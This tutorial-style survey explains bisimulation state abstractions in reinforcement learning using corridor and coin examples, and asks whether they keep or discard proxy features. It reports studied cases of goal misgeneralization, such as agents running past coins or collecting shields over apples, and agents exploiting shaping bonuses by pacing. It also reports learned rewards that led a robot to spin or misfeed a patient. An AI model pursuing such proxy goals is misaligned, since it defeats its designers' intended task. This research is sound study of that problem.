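# Bisimulation abstractions and proxy features: how the training reward decides what a representation keeps

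## Background: states, rewards, and intended and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Many situations differ only in ways that don't affect the agent's task, such as the colour of the sky above a road. Bisimulation is a rule that groups two situations together when they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent situations, and several research groups have trained neural networks to follow this grouping. Bisimulation uses the reward to determine which differences matter, but the reward an agent receives in training may fit more than one goal. If a coin is always beside a wall during training, an agent rewarded for reaching the coin is also rewarded for reaching the wall, and it may learn to head for walls. It is not obvious whether bisimulation would help or harm in such cases.

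### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its five parts:

- the states S, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- the actions A open to the agent;
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
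- the reward R(s, a), a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) describes Markov decision processes as worlds in which the current state and the agent's action fully predict the next reward and the probability of each next state, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it reached the current state.

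A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a state s under π, V^π(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach.

An agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right, with a coin in cell 4 and a wall just beyond it. It can step left or right, and a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 10 for taking the coin, which it can do only once, and 0 for every other step. The optimal policy is "always step right". With γ = 0.9, this policy has a value of 10 in cell 3, 9 in cell 2 and 8.1 in cell 1, because each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9. A policy that steps left or right at random has a value of about 4.3 in cell 1.

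Designers use the reward to express what they want. Abel assumes Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. He adds that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment. Even if the hypothesis holds, the agent learns only from the training reward, the signal it receives while learning, which covers only the states it visits in training.

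### Encoders and state abstractions

A computer can store the value of each of the four cells in a table. With images this becomes hopeless. In the driving simulator that Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used, five roof cameras gave the agent a picture of 84 by 420 pixels at each step, and two such pictures hardly ever match exactly. Agents of this kind can use an encoder, a learned function φ that turns an observation o into a shorter vector x = φ(o). The policy then acts on x alone. (A single image may also leave out part of the state, such as the speed of another car, and a common remedy is to feed the encoder several successive frames.)

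Echchahed and Castro explain that an encoder can keep too much information, which slows learning, or too little, which prevents the agent from reaching the optimal policy. The second error is hard to repair later because the policy cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

The theory of state abstraction studies the same tradeoff formally. A state abstraction is a rule that groups states so that each group can be treated as one state. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), this framework begins to merge with the study of learned features in deep reinforcement learning, where an encoder that maps two images to the same point has put them in the same group. Abel illustrates state abstraction with a hiker who wants to get back to a tent across a river. Six abstract states, including the bridge and the camp, are enough to plan the trip, so the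 abstraction can leave out the drifting clouds. A hiker trying to stay dry would need an abstraction that includes them.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, built a small grid world whose states have four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Colour and counter each take d values, so the number of states grows with d². An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action keeps X, Y and colour, so its size grows only with d. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just X and Y, so its size does not depend on d. An abstraction that preserves only the best action needs just X. This last abstraction compresses the most, but a standard planning algorithm run on the compressed problem returns a policy that is suboptimal in the original one. This happens because the abstraction merges states that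 share a best action but may differ considerably in expected future reward.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward of a group of states as a weighted average of its members' rewards, Σ ω(s)R(s, a), where the weights ω can be any probability distribution over the group. Suppose an abstraction of the corridor records the agent's cell but drops the coin's position. The group "cell 3" then contains a state with the coin ahead in cell 4 and a state with the coin behind in cell 1. If the weights follow the training data, in which the coin was always in cell 4, a step right from this group has a reward of 10. A planner will therefore go right even when the coin is behind the agent, and nothing in training would reveal the error.

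Walsh and colleagues give a related warning about their own method, which finds the relevant variables on a sample of tasks and reuses them on new ones. If the sample is small or the new task is rare, the chosen variables may not be sufficient for the best policy. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) likewise warn that a representation that depends on one task's reward may discard features essential for control in another.

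### Intended features, proxy features and goal misgeneralization

The intended feature is the property of a state that the corridor's designers want the agent to pursue, which here is being at the coin. Being at the wall is a proxy feature, a property that accompanies the intended feature in training but can occur without it. A separating state has one of these features but not the other, such as the end of the corridor when the coin is not there. The table compares a reward for the coin with a reward for the wall.

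| Where the agent arrives | Occurs in training? | Reward for the coin | Reward for the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cell, no coin | yes | 0 | 0 |
| End of the corridor, coin there | yes | 10 | 10 |
| End of the corridor, no coin | no | 0 | 10 |
| Open cell with the coin | no | 10 | 0 |

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast for whole levels, where a level is one layout of the environment, such as a particular maze. The paper compares a true goal with a proxy goal, both of which are reward functions. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is suboptimal for the true goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise. In the paper's example, a mouse's true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually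 lies. A mouse that goes to the corner misses the cheese only when the cheese is elsewhere and off the mouse's path.

A level can contain a separating state without being distinguishing. Suppose the coin is in cell 3 of the corridor and the agent starts in cell 1. An agent heading for the wall picks up the coin on its way and loses no reward, so we can't tell from its return which goal it has. The level still contains a separating state, because the agent receives the reward in a cell with no wall beside it.

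Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that does well in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one, an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level later ran past coins placed elsewhere.

The word "competently" in this definition excludes failures of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed this bot around the obstacles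 and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting.

Langosco and colleagues call a case goal misgeneralization if the reward in the new environment is low and a mixture of reward-seeking agents explains the observed behaviour better than a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally. A system "pursues" the wall, in this usage, if the goal "reach the wall" describes its behaviour well.

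Langosco and colleagues argue that the failure can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. They regard both conditions as easy to meet in practice. These conditions do not guarantee the failure, which also depends heavily on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

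### A wrong reward and an undecided one

An agent may run to the wall for either of two reasons. The designers may have rewarded reaching the wall because a wall was easier to detect than a coin. The agent then does what earned it reward, and the mistake is in the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this kind of error goal misspecification. Alternatively, the reward function may reward only reaching the coin, but training never included a state where rewarding the coin differed from rewarding the wall. The reward function is then correct, but the training data don't determine which goal the agent learns.

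The training data alone cannot show which history occurred, because the two reward columns in the table agree in every row that training contains. To find out, one has to check what the reward function rewards in a separating state. Further training in such states supplies the missing information if the function rewards the coin, but teaches the agent to leave the coin behind if it rewards the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume a reliable reward for the true goal in distinguishing levels, though they concede that real reward functions may go wrong in these corner cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a project can suffer from both faults at once.

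Training can also leave a goal nearly undecided. In one of the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which shields were useful because monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained evidence against this habit, since the agent had sometimes eaten apples for reward and had never earned anything from a shield, but there was too little pressure to act on that evidence. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included situations without monsters, generalized correctly.

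Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore end at that policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible. It doesn't predict which policy training will find, because it doesn't model inductive bias.

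### The hope for behavioural equivalence

Zhang and colleagues used bisimulation to keep irrelevant details out of a representation. An encoder that has to reconstruct its input must represent clouds and buildings, since they fill much of the picture. The researchers wanted an encoder that would treat two views of a road as equal when the direction of the road and the positions of the other cars matched, even if the weather and the makes of car differed. They counted a feature as relevant if it affects the reward now or affects something that will influence the reward later. They also claimed that the resulting representation is robust to spurious correlations, by which they meant changes in factors with no causal influence on the reward.

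If behavioural equivalence removes whatever has no bearing on reward, it might remove a proxy feature too. In the corridor, the coin gives reward and the wall does not, so the wall might be removed along with the clouds, leaving the agent only the coin to pursue. But an encoder has only the training data to go by, and there the wall is present every time the reward arrives, whereas the clouds come and go while the reward stays the same. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures which usually improve generalization can do harm when the goal is wrong, because an agent with a better model of its world plans more competently towards the wrong end. An encoder that dropped the clouds and the coin but kept the wall would be an example. Whether a rule that discards irrelevant detail can also discard a proxy depends first on exactly how it uses the reward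 to decide that two states are equivalent.

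## How bisimulation uses reward to merge states

Bisimulation comes from the study of concurrent processes. Larsen and Skou introduced the probabilistic version in 1991, building on earlier work by Park and Milner. Roughly, two states of a process match if every transition from one has a counterpart from the other, and the states they lead to also match. Dean and Givan applied the idea to Markov decision processes in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997). In 2003, Givan, Dean and Greig compared several ways of treating states as equivalent and judged bisimulation the most appropriate. The definition needed only a slight change to include rewards, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup note in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004), and this change lets the reward influence which states merge.

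### The two conditions

Suppose a relation sorts all the states into groups. It is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

- **Equal rewards:** R(s, a) = R(t, a).
- **Equal chances of reaching each group:** P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C, where P(C | s, a) is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over the states s′ in C.

The second condition compares only the groups that next states belong to, so two states can match even if they have no next states in common.

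This makes the definition circular, because checking the groups requires already having them. More than one grouping can pass the test. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a grouping with every state on its own always passes. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation relation groups them together, and the largest bisimulation relation merges every bisimilar pair. An algorithm can find this relation by starting with a grouping that is too coarse and splitting groups until both conditions hold.

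### Partition refinement on a short corridor

In the earlier corridor example, taking the coin in cell 4 earns 10 and every other step earns 0. Suppose cell 3 also has a lamp. Whenever the agent enters cell 3, the lamp is lit with probability ½ and dark otherwise. Once the agent has the coin, it can earn nothing more, so a single state, End, can represent everything afterwards. This leaves five states.

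| State | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | cell 1, reward 0 | cell 2, reward 0 |
| Cell 2 | cell 1, reward 0 | cell 3, lit or dark with probability ½ each, reward 0 |
| Cell 3, lit | cell 2, reward 0 | End, reward 10 |
| Cell 3, dark | cell 2, reward 0 | End, reward 10 |
| End | End, reward 0 | End, reward 0 |

Dean and Givan adapted an algorithm for shrinking automata to this problem. It first groups states by immediate reward alone. It then looks for a group whose members have different chances of reaching some group under some action, splits it, and repeats until no such group remains. On the corridor it runs as follows:

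1. A step right earns 10 in both versions of cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. The groups are {cell 1, cell 2, End} and {cell 3 lit, cell 3 dark}.
2. A step right from cell 2 always reaches the second group, while a step right from cell 1 or End never does. Cell 2 therefore leaves its group, which gives {cell 1, End}, {cell 2} and {cell 3 lit, cell 3 dark}.
3. A step right from cell 1 reaches the new group {cell 2}, but a step right from End does not. Cell 1 and End separate.
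4. Both versions of cell 3 lead left to cell 2 and right to End. No group needs splitting, and the algorithm stops.

The five states have become four, and the description no longer includes the lamp. Only the first step used rewards. The later steps carried the resulting distinction backwards through the transitions, which put cells 1 and 2 in different groups even though no single move from either cell earns a reward.

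Dean and Givan prove that the algorithm never has to undo a split, because if two states in a group differ in their chance of reaching some group, they can't share a group in the final answer. The final answer is the unique coarsest grouping that meets both conditions. An exact solution of the reduced problem gives an exact solution of the original one.

If we change one reward so that the coin earns only 9 when the lamp is dark, the first step puts the two versions of cell 3 in separate groups, and the algorithm ends with each of the five states in its own group. The lamp and the agent's movements haven't changed, but a description of the corridor must now include the lamp.

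The change in rewards can also affect other states. For example, there could be a second version of cell 2 where a step right leads to cell 3 lit with probability 0.9 instead of ½. Under the original rewards, it is bisimilar to the ordinary cell 2, because a step right from either leads to the group {cell 3 lit, cell 3 dark} with probability 1. The new rewards split that group, so the two versions of cell 2 are no longer bisimilar.

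Ferns and colleagues show how sensitive bisimulation is with a four-state example. When all four states have a reward of 0, they are bisimilar. If one state has any positive reward, it forms its own group, and the others separate unless they have exactly the same chance of reaching it. In the corridor, a reward of 9.99 for the coin in the dark splits the states just as a reward of 9 does. This is a practical problem because researchers usually estimate rewards and probabilities from data, and two estimates almost never match exactly.

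### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the relation with a distance d(s, t) that is zero exactly when s and t are bisimilar and small when they nearly are. It is the solution of the equation

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W₁(d)(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

The two terms correspond to the two conditions of the relation. The first is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discounted difference between the next states, which the distance d itself measures. The maximum picks out the action that makes s and t look most different. (Strictly, d is a pseudometric, since two distinct states can be at distance zero.)

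W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. It is the least total work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. If each distribution is a unit of sand spread over the states, moving an amount m of sand from state u to state v takes m × d(u, v) work.

If the coin in the cell 2 example earns 10 in the light and 9 in the dark, the states "cell 3 lit" and "cell 3 dark" are at distance 1, because a step right from each leads to End and the rewards differ by 1. Turning the 50/50 distribution into the 90/10 distribution requires moving 0.4 of the probability from dark to lit, which gives a distance of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 between the distributions. With γ = 0.9, the two versions of cell 2 are at distance 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the coin earns 10 in either case, lit and dark are at distance zero, so moving probability between them adds nothing to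 the distance between the two versions of cell 2. If it earns 9.99 in the dark, lit and dark are at distance 0.01, whereas under the relation they would simply be different.

### Why the equation has one solution

The unknown d appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one. Let F be the operation that takes any candidate distance d and returns the right-hand side.

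Suppose two candidates d and d′ differ by at most δ on every pair of states. A transport plan that minimizes the expected distance under one candidate moves a total probability of 1, so its expected distance is at most δ larger under the other. The two Wasserstein distances therefore differ by at most δ, and F multiplies this difference by γ. The reward term is the same for both candidates, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the difference, so F(d) and F(d′) differ by at most γδ.

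An operation that shrinks every disagreement in this way is a contraction, and *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives its rate as γ. There can be only one solution, because F would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving each unchanged, which is impossible. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) also uses this theorem for problems with infinitely many states.

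The same argument lets us compute the distances by starting with zero everywhere and applying F repeatedly. The table shows the result for the original corridor, with γ = 0.9. The two versions of cell 3 stay at distance zero from each other throughout, so they share one entry.

| Pair of states | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 and End | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
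| Cell 2 and End | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cell 1 and End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cell 2 and cell 3 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Cell 1 and cell 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Cell 1 and cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

In the second round, a step right earns 0 from cell 2 and 10 from cell 3, a difference of 10. The step leads to cell 3 and End respectively, which were 10 apart after the first round, so the total is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. A step left gives a total of 0, so the maximum is 19.

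The zeros in the table match the groups that partition refinement produces. After one round, cell 1, cell 2 and End are all still at distance zero from each other. After two rounds, only cell 1 and End of those three are still at distance zero. After three rounds, the only zero left is the one for the lamp.

The distances in the corridor stop changing after three rounds, but in longer problems with random transitions they may only approach the solution. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. To bring the error below 1% of its starting value, 44 rounds are enough with γ = 0.9, and 459 are enough with γ = 0.99.

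Each round also requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. Ferns and colleagues put this at the order of |A||S|⁴ log|S| operations per round, against |A||S|³ for the whole of partition refinement. They also tried a metric based on total variation, which adds up the differences in the chance of reaching each group, regardless of how far apart the groups are. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster in their tests, but at high discount factors it switched abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything as they loosened the tolerance. Castro notes that the exact methods need a complete list of the states, so they can't be used for continuous state spaces.

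Papers weight the two terms of the equation differently. Ferns and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, multiply the reward term by c_R and the transition term by c_T, and suggest c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. This choice multiplies every distance by 1 − γ but doesn't change the groups. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, also consider values of c_T below γ, which give less weight to differences in later rewards.

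### How far apart two states can be

Let D be the largest distance between any two states. For that pair, the reward term is at most Rmax − Rmin, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The transition term is at most γD, because no unit of probability ever has to move further than D. Therefore D ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ).

In the corridor, the limit is 10/0.1 = 100, well above the largest actual distance of 19. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses a slightly tighter limit, replacing Rmax − Rmin with the largest difference in reward between two states under the same action.

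If every reward is the same, the numerator is zero, so every distance is zero and all states fall into one group, whatever the dynamics. The bisimulation relation gives the same result. A single group containing all states meets the first condition because the rewards are equal, and the second because every action leads to that group with probability 1.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it takes, forever, in a building with a thousand rooms, some of them behind locked doors. Bisimulation reduces the building to a single state. It does the same if the reward depends on the action but not on the room, for example if opening a door always earns less than walking. If the agent instead loses 1 per step until it finds the exit, bisimulation separates the rooms according to how the agent can get to the exit, because the penalty stops there.

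Merging all the rooms into a single group doesn't affect the agent's ability to earn the constant reward, since no room is better than any other. But it discards any differences between rooms that a designer might have wanted the agent to notice for another reason. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that a nearly constant reward can cause a similar collapse while an encoder is still learning.

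Without discounting (γ = 1), the limit on D is useless because 1 − γ is zero, and the contraction argument fails too. The corridor's equation then holds with any single number from 10 upwards as the distance between End and each of the three cells, provided the other distances change to match.

Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, select one solution by treating the distance as the value of a two-player game. From a pair of states, a challenger chooses an action to expose a difference in reward. A matcher then pairs up the possible next states to keep later differences small, and in some versions of the game it can also respond with a different action. The challenger collects the difference in reward at every step. The value of this game is always the smallest solution of the equation, which is 10 in the corridor but can be infinite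 in other problems.

### The guarantee about values

The main attraction of the metric is a bound on the optimal value V*, the best expected return available from a state:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The proof follows the iteration above. Let V₀ be zero everywhere, and let Vₙ be the best return from n steps. Suppose the bound holds for Vₙ and dₙ, the distance after n rounds. For a given action, the returns from s and t can differ because of the immediate reward or because of the next states. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected value of Vₙ by at most dₙ(u, v), so the difference due to the next states is at most the Wasserstein distance. Adding the reward difference gives the expression inside the maximum that defines dₙ₊₁, so the bound holds in the next round and, in the limit, for V* and d.

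Sometimes the bound is exact, meaning that the distance between two states equals the difference in their optimal values. Cells 3, 2 and 1 have optimal values of 10, 9 and 8.1, which are also their distances from End, where the value is 0. When the coin earns 9 in the dark, the two versions of cell 2 have values of 8.55 and 8.91, and the distance between them is 0.36.

But the bound can be very loose. Cells 2 and 3 differ in value by only 1, yet the distance between them is 19. An agent in cell 3 gets the coin one step earlier than an agent in cell 2. The difference in value subtracts one reward from the other (10 − 9 = 1), but the metric adds the absolute differences at each step (10 + 9 = 19). A small distance therefore guarantees similar values, but states that are far apart can have similar values too.

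In a more extreme example from Castro, action a earns a reward of K at every step in one state, action b does so in another, and all other actions earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, both states have a value of 10K, but the distance between them is also 10K, the largest that the limit on D allows, because the metric compares a only with a and b only with b. Lax bisimulation removes this problem by letting an action in one state match a different action in the other. Castro's on-policy bisimulation avoids it by comparing only the behaviour that one given policy produces.

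The guarantee also covers approximate grouping. Ferns and colleagues choose some seed states and group each seed with every state within a distance ε of it. In the convention used above, the optimal value of a group then differs from that of any member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Suppose the coin earns 9.9 in the dark and we merge the two versions of cell 3 with ε = 0.1. The bound is then 2, but the actual error is only 0.05 if the merged state earns the average reward of 9.95. In tests on a 25-cell grid, Ferns and colleagues used a tighter version of the bound. It also became looser as γ rose, although its shape closely followed that of the true error.

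### Coarser ways of merging states

A designer who cares only about good decisions may not need all the distinctions that bisimulation keeps. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier methods of state abstraction into five types by what each preserves, and Walsh and colleagues summarize how these types affect planning and learning. Planning here means computing the best policy for the grouped states from a known model, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience.

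| What the states in a group share | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group (bisimulation) | optimal | optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy | optimal | optimal |
| The best action and its value | optimal | optimal choices, but the estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed |
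| The best action only | can be suboptimal | can be suboptimal |

Bisimulation has the strictest conditions for merging states. Suppose the corridor also has a side room where a step right earns a reward of 9 and leads to End, and a step left leads to cell 1. Under the optimal policy, the side room and cell 2 have the same action values: 9 for a step right and 7.29 for a step left. An abstraction based on optimal action values can therefore merge them. Bisimulation keeps them apart, at a distance of 18, because the reward comes immediately in the side room but one step later from cell 2. An abstraction that preserves action values under every policy also keeps them apart, since a policy that turns back at cell 3 would never collect the coin after leaving cell 2.

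If a step left from the side room led to End instead, its value would be zero. The side room and cell 2 would then have different optimal action values, but an abstraction that records only the best action and its value could still merge them.

Walsh and colleagues note that the value-based types often compress a problem more, but that knowing the values generally requires solving the problem first. Bisimulation needs only the rewards and transition probabilities, but it keeps differences the optimal policy may never encounter, such as what would happen if the agent turned back one step before the coin. An abstraction that preserves only the best action could group the entire corridor together, because "step right" is optimal in every state. Bisimulation still separates cells 1, 2 and 3, since each is a different number of steps from the reward.

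## Which features survive exact bisimulation

Partition refinement starts by sorting states according to their rewards, but exact bisimulation doesn't keep every feature that predicts reward. A wall that stands beside the coin 99% of the time predicts the reward very well, yet exact bisimulation discards it unless two states that differ only in the wall sometimes differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching some group.

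### Four states with a coin and a wall

Let i be 1 if the coin (the intended feature) is present and 0 if it is absent, and define p the same way for the wall (the proxy feature). A state is a pair (i, p). The agent can choose "take", which gives a reward of i, or "leave", which gives a reward of 0. Either action ends the episode.

| State | Reward for "take" | Reward for "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1): coin and wall | 1 | 0 |
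| (1,0): coin, no wall | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1): wall, no coin | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0): neither | 0 | 0 |

The wall affects neither reward, and every action leads to the same end state, so (1,1) is bisimilar to (1,0), and (0,1) is bisimilar to (0,0). The partition keeps i and discards p. In the metric, states that differ only in the wall are at distance 0, and states that differ only in the coin are at distance 1.

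In this example, leaving never earns more reward than taking, so an agent could always take. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for taking would make the best action depend on the state. It would not change the distances between the four states, because the reward for taking would fall by the same amount in each.

Now suppose that 49.5% of episodes start in (1,1), 49.5% in (0,0), and 0.5% in each of the other two states. The coin and the wall then agree 99% of the time, so guessing from the wall alone whether taking yields a reward would be right 99% of the time. The partition stays the same, and would do so even if the two features disagreed once in a million episodes, because neither condition in the definition of bisimulation depends on how often a state occurs. But the rare states must exist for the rewards to distinguish the two features. Comparing (1,1) with (1,0) shows that the wall makes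 no difference, and comparing (1,1) with (0,1) shows that the coin does.

Even with all four states present, p survives if the reward, the dynamics or the agent's view of the world changes in certain ways.

### Rewards that pay for the proxy

If "take" pays p instead of i, the groups become {(1,1), (0,1)} and {(1,0), (0,0)}. The partition now keeps the wall and discards the coin. With the charge of 0.5, the optimal policy leaves a coin that has no wall beside it and chooses "take" where there is only a wall. Correcting the reward later would not repair this if the encoder stayed fixed, because the policy's input would not show whether a coin was there.

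A reward can also depend on both features. If "take" gives a reward of 0.9i + 0.1p, the four states have rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so each forms its own group. Any positive weight on p, however small, separates (1,1) from (1,0).

Designers are unlikely to write the wrong feature into a reward knowingly, but a reward learned from human judgements can pick one up. In preference-based reward learning, a person compares two recorded attempts at a task, and a neural network learns a reward function r̂ that accounts for the choices. If r̂(A) is the total learned reward of attempt A, the standard model puts the probability that the person prefers B to A at

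exp(r̂(B)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))).

If reaching the coin and reaching the wall coincide in nearly all the recorded attempts, a function that rewards reaching the wall accounts for nearly all the preferences.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of error in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. The researchers generated preferences from a known true reward so they could check the result. They mixed varying amounts of random action into an expert policy and ranked the attempts by their true return. They trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons between these attempts, then trained one policy on the learned reward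 and another on the true one, for a million steps each.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy a higher score than the successful one (277 against 124 in Feeding). The failures therefore came from the learned reward rather than from poor policy training.

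In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training data, so the learned reward increased slightly with speed. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in that data. In Feeding, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute difference. The learned reward was therefore higher when the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head than when it fed the patient.

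Tien and colleagues also removed from the network's input features that play no part in the true reward. In Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of features removed. In Feeding, removing them brought no apparent benefit, because the reward needs the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

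None of these experiments used bisimulation, but they show the kind of reward it might be given. The effect on a representation would vary between tasks. Exact bisimulation would keep the speed of the Reacher arm even under the true reward, since speed affects where the arm will be next. In Feeding, the signed difference determines the absolute difference, so a representation that kept the signed difference would still contain what the true task requires.

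Another version of Feeding is closer to a case where bisimulation discards a feature that matters to the task. Tien and colleagues hid some of the relevant features, including the food, from the reward network. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward network received all the relevant features. A policy with the same limited inputs, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time. A reward function that doesn't take the food as an input cannot depend on it directly. If the food also has no effect on how the spoon moves, bisimulation under that reward merges a full spoon with an empty one.

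Tien and colleagues distinguish their failures from goal misgeneralization, because the error was already in the reward when the policy started to learn.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward can also bring p into the partition even when maximising it still produces exactly the right behaviour. Designers often speed up learning by adding small extra rewards, such as a bonus for getting closer to the end of the corridor. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. If the agent earns a bonus for each step towards the wall and loses nothing by stepping back, it can collect a high reward by pacing back and forth.

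Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Consider what this adds to the return over the first two steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do those at every later step. If the end state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add −Φ(s₀) to the episode's return. This amount depends only on the starting state, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

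In the four-state example, suppose a designer uses the wall as a hint and sets Φ = 0.5p. Every action ends the episode, so the bonus is −0.5p.

| State | Shaped reward for "take" | Shaped reward for "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |

Taking is still worth 1 more than leaving when there is a coin, and the two actions are still equally good when there is none. But (1,1) and (1,0), which were bisimilar, are now at distance 0.5.

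Shaping changes the other distances too. The distance between (1,1) and (0,0) falls from 1 to 0.5, because the rewards of these two states now differ by 0.5 under either action. The metric therefore places "coin and wall" as close to "neither" as to "coin, no wall", although taking is the right action in both coin states and the wrong one in "neither". An approximate grouping with a tolerance of 0.5 might merge "coin and wall" with "neither".

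Shaping splits bisimilar states whenever their potentials differ, not only in this example. It lowers the optimal value of each state by its potential. Two bisimilar states had equal optimal values before shaping, so their values now differ by |Φ(s) − Φ(t)|. The distance between two states is at least the difference between their optimal values, so the two are no longer bisimilar. Shaping can also merge states that were separate, but never two states with different sets of best actions, because bisimilar states have the same optimal value for every action.

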